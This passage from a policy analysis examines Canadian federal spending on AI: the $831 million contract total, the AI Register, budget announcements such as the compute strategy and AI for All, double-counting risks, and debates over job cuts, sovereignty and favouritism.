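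The government published the Register in November 2025, nearly three months before employees began using the tool, so any entry for the tool could at best show a system in development. The official description lists the Register's update frequency as "not planned".

The department has not published the figures from its tests, so nobody can judge whether the tool is worth its price. Suppose it saves 40 minutes per claim and an employee's time costs $60 an hour (both figures are invented). Each claim would then save $40 in staff time, and the department would have to process 625,000 claims to recover $25 million. Veterans also benefit from faster decisions, so the tool could be worthwhile even if it never saved that much.

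The government doesn't know how much AI will save it overall. Stephen Burt, its chief data officer, told The Canadian Press in September 2025 that officials were "still plumbing the extent" to which AI would produce specific savings.

### Earlier attempts to count federal AI

MPs had asked for a similar list long before Mahal did. In November 2018, they asked about spending on "commercial AI technology and related products" since November 4, 2015, the day Justin Trudeau's government took office (openparliament.ca, 2018). A nearly identical question dated January 30, 2023 was about spending since January 1, 2019 (openparliament.ca, 2023). It covered the supplier, amount, description, purchase date and file number of every item, and the tasks for which each institution used AI.

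The 2023 answer covers a period that ends about where Mahal's begins, but the two don't combine well into a series because the questions differed. The earlier question was about spending on commercial products, while Mahal asked for the value of any arrangement related to AI. A rise from one answer to the next could come from the broader wording as easily as from more buying.

MPs raised the subject twice more in 2023. In May, one asked whether the RCMP, CSIS, CSE and other bodies had used AI to gather information on Canadians, and how often any government entity had used it inappropriately, according to openparliament.ca. The November question, also on openparliament.ca, came closest to combining the records because it covered each department's impact assessments, its AI suppliers, the amounts paid to them and any breaches of the directive. Answers to a similar question that also covered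 measured results would supply most of what is missing today.

Joanna Redden, an associate professor at Western University in London, Ontario, tried to count the systems from outside government. Her database, the TAG (Tracking Automated Government) Register, listed 303 automated tools when The Canadian Press reported on it in April 2024, and federal agencies used 95% of them. The work took her two years. Toronto Metropolitan University's *New Research Reveals AI in Nearly 300 Canadian Federal Government Projects* (2024) also credits the researchers Sananda Sahoo, Effie Sapuridis, Janet Allen and JP Mann. The team used news reports, documents tabled in Parliament and access-to-information requests. Officials later used some of the same kinds of sources for the government's own Register.

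Redden counted tools rather than money, and the sources often didn't show when or why an agency had introduced a system, what data it used, or whether it was still running. A document tabled in January 2023, for example, showed that the border agency was developing an algorithm to find guns in postal X-rays and that Global Affairs Canada was experimenting with AI-written briefing notes. When reporters followed up in 2024, the border agency declined to give an update and Global Affairs did not respond, CTV News reported.

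At the time, the government had published only 18 impact assessments. The Treasury Board explained that the directive covers AI with a direct impact on people or businesses, and that many federal uses, such as tracking invasive plants, have no such impact. Das and colleagues cite a finding that only 4% of the 303 tools, or about 12, had a public assessment, and treat it as evidence of a gap between the rules and practice. The Treasury Board's explanation is reasonable but incomplete. The 4% is not a compliance rate, because the directive may not cover all 303 tools. The government would have to say how many of them needed an assessment before anyone could calculate that rate.

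### Britain's answer to a similar question

On March 9, 2026, the day Mahal filed Q-937, a British MP or peer asked for the total value of AI-related contracts that all government departments had awarded since July 2024, and how much had gone to British firms. Ian Murray, a technology minister, answered a week later. He gave no total and pointed to two websites that list government contracts above £12,000, according to *Government Departments* (2026), a page on Parallel Parliament, which republishes British parliamentary records.

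The Canadian answer took much longer than Murray's but was far more useful. The person who received Murray's reply still had to decide which of the listed contracts involve AI, as does anyone reading Canada's published contracts. Canadian officials made that decision themselves, though inconsistently in places, and gave Mahal amounts that reporters could add up.

Britain may have the better method for keeping track of new systems. In February 2026, Murray acknowledged that no single mechanism counted every AI tool in government. But he said that before a team receives money for a tool covered by the country's algorithmic transparency standard, it must commit to publishing a record of the tool, according to Parallel Parliament. Some teams may be slow to follow through, but asking at the budget stage gives departments a reason to cooperate, and officials know the expected cost by then.

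### Changes in Canada since May 2026

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada held a public consultation on AI transparency from July 23 to September 23, 2026. *Have your say on advancing AI transparency in Canada* (2026) lists the consultation's five areas, which include labelling AI-generated content and tracking serious incidents, but not government spending.

Carney launched Digital Transformation Canada in September. *Implementing AI in Government* (Governance Matters, 2026) reports that it will combine Shared Services Canada with parts of the Treasury Board Secretariat, the procurement department and Employment and Social Development Canada. Putting more of the government's technology work in one place could make central record-keeping easier, but the announced plan leaves open who will run the AI Register.

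A second version of the Register is the change most likely to matter. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* sets a deadline of the end of 2026, and in June officials reported that a draft was on schedule. According to the Secretariat, they had consulted the public from January to March and planned to publish their findings in the fall.

The plan calls for information about how each model was trained, its quality assurance, its handling of bias and its "success metrics". If departments report measured results under "success metrics" rather than expected ones, the new Register could be the first place to show whether federal AI systems work. The list does not include cost. For systems the government buys, adding the procurement number of any related contract would largely fill that gap, since most of the contract values are already public.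 For systems built in-house, departments would have to start recording staff time.

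## How the total relates to federal AI programs and budgets

The $831 million is small next to what Ottawa has promised for AI in its budgets and strategies. Between April 2024 and November 2026, the government made five large announcements totalling about $7.2 billion, of which roughly $1.3 billion repeats earlier promises. The remaining $5.9 billion is spread over several years, and much of it has no recipient yet.

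### The five announcements

The April 2024 budget contained a $2.4 billion package. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Securing Canada’s Global AI Advantage* (2026), a briefing note for Solomon, gives the breakdown. The largest part is the $2 billion Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy, which pays for three things:

- The AI Compute Challenge ($700 million) supports large private projects such as Cohere's.
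- The AI Compute Access Fund ($300 million) covers part of what Canadian companies pay for computing power.
- Public supercomputing gets up to $1 billion. This includes $705 million for a Canadian-owned supercomputer, $95 million for a secure facility led by Shared Services Canada and the National Research Council, and $200 million for more immediate needs.

Of the other $400 million, $200 million went to regional development agencies, which support businesses in particular parts of the country. Another $100 million went to a National Research Council program for smaller companies, $50 million to workers affected by AI, and $50 million to a new Canadian AI Safety Institute.

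In November 2025, the government proposed $925.6 million over five years for public AI infrastructure. Only $125.6 million of this was new. As ISED told the minister in briefing notes, the other $800 million came from funds the government had already set aside. Funding for the supercomputer and the secure facility in the 2024 package adds up to exactly $800 million, so Budget 2025 probably announced the same two projects again with some extra money.

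Carney launched a national strategy, AI for All, on June 4, 2026. Several of its measures top up existing programs, as Riehl (2026) noted in *Canada’s AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending*. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* lists ten new commitments with dollar amounts, totalling $2.36 billion. More than half of that, $1.35 billion, expands programs or projects from the 2024 package. The largest of the ten commitments are $700 million more for the Compute Access Fund, $500 million more for the regional agencies, and a $500 million Canadian Tech Growth Fund that can buy shares in AI companies.

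The strategy also mentions earlier funding, such as $1.75 billion from Budget 2025 for venture capital and "more than $2 billion in existing investments" in compute. All the federal program amounts in the document add up to about $8.5 billion.

The regional money came up again on October 13, when Solomon announced that "an additional $500 million over five years" was available. He was opening applications for the money promised in June. The Federal Economic Development Agency for Southern Ontario's *Government of Canada expands support to adopt and commercialize artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the initiative as part of AI for All and gives its total funding as $700 million, which is the original $200 million plus one increase of $500 million. (The AI Compute Challenge and the increase to the Compute Access Fund are also $700 million each, but all three are separate.)

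The budget of November 5, 2026, included $1 billion over five years for a Government Transformation Fund to modernize technology in the public service.

| Announcement | Amount ($ million) | Period | Already announced ($ million) | New ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 package | 2,400 | Mostly five years | 0 | 2,400 |
| Budget 2025, public AI infrastructure | 926 | Five years | 800 | 126 |
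| AI for All, June 2026 | 2,360 | Varies, often unstated | 0 | 2,360 |
| Regional initiative, October 2026 | 500 | Five years | 500 | 0 |
| Budget 2026, Government Transformation Fund | 1,000 | Five years | 0 | 1,000 |
| Total | 7,186 | | 1,300 | 5,886 |

The $5.9 billion probably overstates new AI money, because the Government Transformation Fund is for information technology in general. A commitment can also involve no new money. Budget 2025 proposed $4.5 million a year for Statistics Canada to measure AI, for example, but the agency must fund it all from its existing budget.

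### Why these amounts can't be added to the $831 million

The $831 million total and the $2.4 billion package both include Cohere's $240 million, which comes from the package's AI Compute Challenge. Adding the two figures gives $3.231 billion, which counts that contribution twice. Subtracting it once gives $2.991 billion.

A researcher could easily count the $240 million contribution more than twice. It is part of the AI Compute Challenge, which AI for All also includes in its "existing investments." The federal grants database lists the agreement under the Strategic Innovation Fund, so someone adding up spending by program could count it both there and under the compute strategy.

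The published breakdown confirms only one overlap, Cohere, but there may be smaller ones. The National Research Council reported 61 AI contracts to Mahal and also gets part of the $200 million for immediate computing needs. If it bought chips or computing time with that money before March 2026, those contracts could be counted in both figures.

Even without any overlap, the sum of the $831 million and the budget figures would mean very little. The $831 million is the value of agreements that institutions had made by March 9, 2026, while the budget figures are limits on planned government spending, in some cases until 2031. Over time, institutions will sign agreements that use the planned money. If an MP asked Mahal's question again in 2029, the answers would include contracts paid for by the Government Transformation Fund, and adding them to the fund's $1 billion would count them twice.

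The two figures also cover mostly different activities. The payroll contract, the veterans' tool and the Bank of Canada's Copilot licences are purchases for the institutions' own use, and none is among the programs listed in the 2024 package. Most of the package supports companies and researchers, usually through contributions, which Mahal didn't list in his question. On May 12, 2026, the day before The Canadian Press published its total, the government announced the first $66 million from the Compute Access Fund, for 44 projects by smaller companies. Mahal's question probably wouldn't have covered that money even if the government had awarded it a year earlier.

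Some of the newer programs will be even harder to compare with contracts. The Tech Growth Fund can buy shares, which the government may later sell at a profit or a loss. Budget 2025 also allowed the Canada Infrastructure Bank, a Crown corporation that finances public infrastructure, to invest in AI projects. A $100 million investment that the bank gets back with interest costs taxpayers much less than a $100 million software contract.

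The table does not include Carney's October 2026 promise of up to $1.6 billion for Cohere. The Tech Growth Fund could not pay the full $1.6 billion alone, because that is more than three times the fund's size.

### From a budget to a payment

A federal budget sets out planned spending, but the government needs Parliament's approval "to make expenditures", according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Supplementary Estimates (C), 2025-26* (2026). It usually asks for this in the estimates, which are detailed spending requests for each department. MPs and senators then vote on an appropriation bill, which sets the most each department can spend in one fiscal year. A five-year program therefore normally needs approval five times.

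The table follows the Cohere contribution through these stages.

| Stage | What happens | Cohere's $240 million |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | The government announces an amount over several years | April 2024, as part of $2 billion for compute |
| Selection | Officials set the program's rules and ministers choose a recipient | December 2024, when Freeland announced "up to" $240 million |
| Parliamentary approval | Parliament approves the department's spending for one year at a time | Part of the industry department's yearly funding |
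| Agreement | The department and the recipient sign terms | In effect from March 10, 2025 |
| Payment | The department pays as the project goes ahead | Amount not in the public grant record |
| Repayment | The recipient pays back what the terms require | Possible until 2049, amount unknown |

The government reached an agreement with Cohere 11 months after budgeting the money. The same budget included the Compute Access Fund, but the government took more than two years to announce the fund's first projects, which used only 22% of its $300 million. Three weeks later, in AI for All, the government promised the fund another $700 million. Officials had to design the program and assess applications, so the slow start doesn't prove that companies don't want the money. But it means a larger budget may not lead to more computing power for several years.

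The amount can shrink at each stage. Suppose a budget promises $100 million over five years. In the first year, Parliament approves $20 million, the department signs one-year agreements worth $15 million, and by the end of March it has paid out $6 million. It would be correct for a minister to announce $100 million, for an answer to Mahal's question to list $15 million, and for an accountant to record $6 million.

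### The public-service money and the job cuts

The $1 billion Government Transformation Fund is the announcement closest in purpose to most of the purchases in the May 2026 total. Pringle (2026), in *Feds to spend $1 billion on digital transformation of public service*, described it as money to adopt AI in departments and services. But the budget passages he quoted describe a broader fund for "transformative" information technology projects that improve services and "help make the public service more productive". Projects without AI, such as a new payroll system, would also fit that description.

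Digital Transformation Canada, which Carney launched in September, will lead the adoption of AI across the public service. Carney made Lightbound, the minister who oversees the Dayforce contract, responsible for it, so Lightbound rather than Solomon will oversee much of the government's future AI buying. The budget also pays for a fellowship program to bring in outside experts for short periods. The program will cost $17.6 million over five years, according to Pringle, but it could matter more than that amount suggests because departments need people who can tell whether a supplier's product works.

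In *Did the budget forget the internet… again?*, a commentary for the Canadian Shield Institute, an economic sovereignty think tank, Osborne (2026) pointed out that the government has given no details of what the $1 billion will buy. She thinks the money could help Canada if departments build their own systems with Canadian suppliers, as France has done with a secure messaging service for its officials. But it could also go to renting more software from foreign companies, as the Bank of Canada does under its agreement with Microsoft.

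The government is spending this money while shrinking its workforce. In Budget 2025, it planned to eliminate 16,000 federal jobs and 1,000 executive positions, according to The Logic's *Budget shows what Carney’s big promises will cost*. In the same budget, it created an Office of Digital Transformation to lead the adoption of AI. A year later, Pringle reported that the government was still on track to cut the public service by 10% by 2029. *Warnings from the front lines of federal cuts* (Macdonald, 2026) put the total cuts to departments at $54 billion over four years.

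Some departments have explicitly linked technology to savings. According to the Government of Canada's list of savings for Budget 2025, the agriculture department planned to spend less partly by automating "time-consuming manual work", but also by reducing management layers and using fewer contractors.

AI spending at this scale can't account for most of the cuts. The fund averages $200 million a year, while the cuts average $13.5 billion. If each of the 16,000 employees costs $150,000 a year in salary and benefits (an assumed figure), the total is $2.4 billion a year. Software that could do all their work would save enough to cover the $1 billion fund in five months, but large government technology projects rarely come close to that return. Most of the savings will have to come from ending programs, doing less or simplifying procedures.

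A bigger risk is that employees will leave before the tools meant to take over their work are ready. They may leave within two or three years, while the fund runs for five and a large system can take even longer to build. The government made this mistake with the Phoenix pay system, when it cut its pay advisors too early. It would be safer to introduce a tool and measure how much work it saves before deciding how many positions to remove.

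The Public Service Alliance of Canada, the largest federal union, similarly argued in *Budget 2026* that the government promises a lot while eliminating the jobs it needs to deliver. In AI for All, the government says AI will support public servants by reducing administrative work, with people overseeing important decisions. Both could be right about individual departments. A department with a backlog of claims could use AI to help its staff catch up, but if it also loses a tenth of its staff, claimants may wait as long as before.

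### The case for domestic capacity

The government's main argument for the compute money, made in AI for All, is that Canada needs infrastructure that cannot be "restricted or withdrawn at the discretion of a foreign government". Canadian researchers train models on foreign cloud services, and companies store sensitive data under foreign law. The government estimates that Canadian companies will need 5.5 gigawatts of AI computing capacity by 2030 and expects large foreign companies to supply much of it. The Canadian-controlled projects it is negotiating would provide 850 megawatts, or about 15% of that capacity.

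That is a realistic goal, since 15% could be enough for hospitals, banks and government departments with the most sensitive data. It is a less convincing reason to subsidize computing for every kind of business, because a company that uses AI to write advertisements probably loses little by running it on an American cloud.

Judging by the strategy's own figures, computing power doesn't seem to be what holds most businesses back. Only 12% of Canadian businesses used AI to produce goods or services in the year to mid-2025, and 78% of those that hadn't adopted it said they didn't see how it would help them. The government names low literacy and low trust as "the binding constraints". Yet the largest item in the strategy is $700 million for compute, while CanCode, which teaches digital skills to schoolchildren, gets $30 million and Solomon's free AI courses cost $13 million. Teaching people is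 cheaper than buying chips, so the amounts don't need to be equal. But if the government is right about the constraints, the extra compute will mostly help companies that already build AI and do much less for the 88% of businesses that weren't using it.

Osborne supports the aim of domestic control but doubts that the spending will achieve it. In Budget 2026, the government promised to help Canadian AI companies access 500 megawatts of "sovereign" compute, but she found no clear definition of "sovereign" in the budget documents. If it only means that the building is in Canada, an American company could qualify, as CoreWeave did when Cohere chose it for the Cambridge data centre. If it means Canadian ownership and control, fewer suppliers can bid and prices may be higher.

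The government plans to provide the 500 megawatts through financial tools such as backstops and offtake agreements. A backstop is a government promise to cover certain losses if a project fails. An offtake agreement is a customer's promise to buy some of what a project will produce. Either can make a bank willing to finance a data centre without an immediate payment from the government. They can also cost the government a great deal later if demand for computing is weak, and a total like the one in May 2026 might not include those costs until then.

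Osborne also thinks the government gives digital infrastructure too little money, compared with $50 billion for the electricity grid and $6.5 billion for forestry. The comparison with the grid is somewhat unfair, because the AI strategy depends on a larger grid to power data centres.

### Safeguards and favoured firms

The Conservatives are more concerned about who gets the money than about the amount. On June 9, 2026, Yonah Martin, deputy leader of the opposition in the Senate, asked what safeguards would keep the new AI money from going to insiders, according to the Senate of Canada's *Question Period* (2026). She cited earlier controversies, including one over GC Strategies, a small firm that received large federal technology contracts. Pierre Moreau, who represents the government in the Senate, replied that building trust required "the utmost transparency" but did not name any specific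 safeguard.

Martin then raised a defence software contract with the American company Palantir. National Defence had reportedly understated the contract's cost by about $30 million in its disclosure. Moreau answered that the contract had gone to the company's Canadian branch after an open competition, but he did not address the understatement. The published breakdown of the May 2026 total does not show whether this contract is included. If it is, and the department gave Mahal the lower value, National Defence's figure of $83.7 million would be about $30 million too low.

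Other MPs have raised similar concerns in writing. Gazan (2025), a New Democrat, asked in *Q-762* which technology companies the government had invested in or partnered with, and what it had done to protect workers from AI-related layoffs. MPs on both the left and the right have therefore asked for names. Lewis (2026), a Conservative, asked in *Q-1351* about the Canada Infrastructure Bank's new role in AI, including how much risk it transfers to taxpayers and why the government made the change through a budget rather than a separate debate in Parliament.

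The government does have one safeguard against favouritism, an open call for proposals for large AI data centres. It had received more than 160 by February 2026 and is evaluating them against seven criteria that include sovereignty, energy use and cost. This is a better process than approaching one company, as long as the government publishes the winners and explains its choices. The call offers less protection in the case of Cohere, which AI for All singles out as a Canadian company at the frontier of AI. When a government wants a national champion and only one company fits the description, a competition can't do much to prevent favouritism. Publishing the terms of each deal would do more, and the Conservatives asked for this after the $1.6 billion announcement.

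### Whether to spend on AI adoption at all

The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning think tank that publishes its own version of the federal budget each year, questions the direction of the policy more than its management. The AI chapter of its *Alternative federal budget 2026-27* (2026) accepts that the tools "show promise in some areas" but argues that they already cause real harm in others, and that Canadians are right to be skeptical of how, and how fast, companies and governments are introducing them.

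The government agrees that Canadians are skeptical of AI, and its strategy cites a survey in which 34% thought AI was good for society and 36% thought it was harmful. It treats this distrust mainly as an obstacle, which it hopes to remove with training, certification and new laws so that 60% of businesses use AI by 2034. The think tank considers the distrust a reasonable response to real problems. If the think tank is right, pursuing an adoption target could push businesses and departments into using tools that don't work well for them. Measuring results before expanding a program would help settle the disagreement, but the government rarely publishes such results for its own AI.

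Bert Blundon, president of the National Union of Public and General Employees (NUPGE), objected that the strategy lacked strong laws and "public control over key infrastructure". In *Dangerous gaps in federal government AI strategy* (2026), NUPGE predicted that private equity firms, many of them foreign, would benefit most. The government has since addressed part of the objection about laws. Budget 2026 includes $176.3 million over five years for a commission to enforce new privacy and online safety laws, according to Osborne. The objection about public control is only partly fair, because half of the $2 billion compute strategy is for public supercomputing. It applies better to the private data centres, where the public may carry some of the risk without owning the buildings.

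Investors were more positive. Ben Bergen, head of the Canadian Venture Capital & Private Equity Association, told Riehl that the industry "welcomes the ambition behind this strategy" and that the measures could attract private investment if the government carried them out well. His members stand to gain, since a public fund that invests alongside them reduces their risk. According to the strategy, Canada ranked fifth in the world for AI venture capital in 2025, with $3.1 billion, which gives some reason to doubt that money is scarce. The government answers that a few deals took most of it. That would justify a fund for companies that private investors overlook, but it is a weak argument for putting up to $1.6 billion into Cohere, which was already raising billions from private investors.
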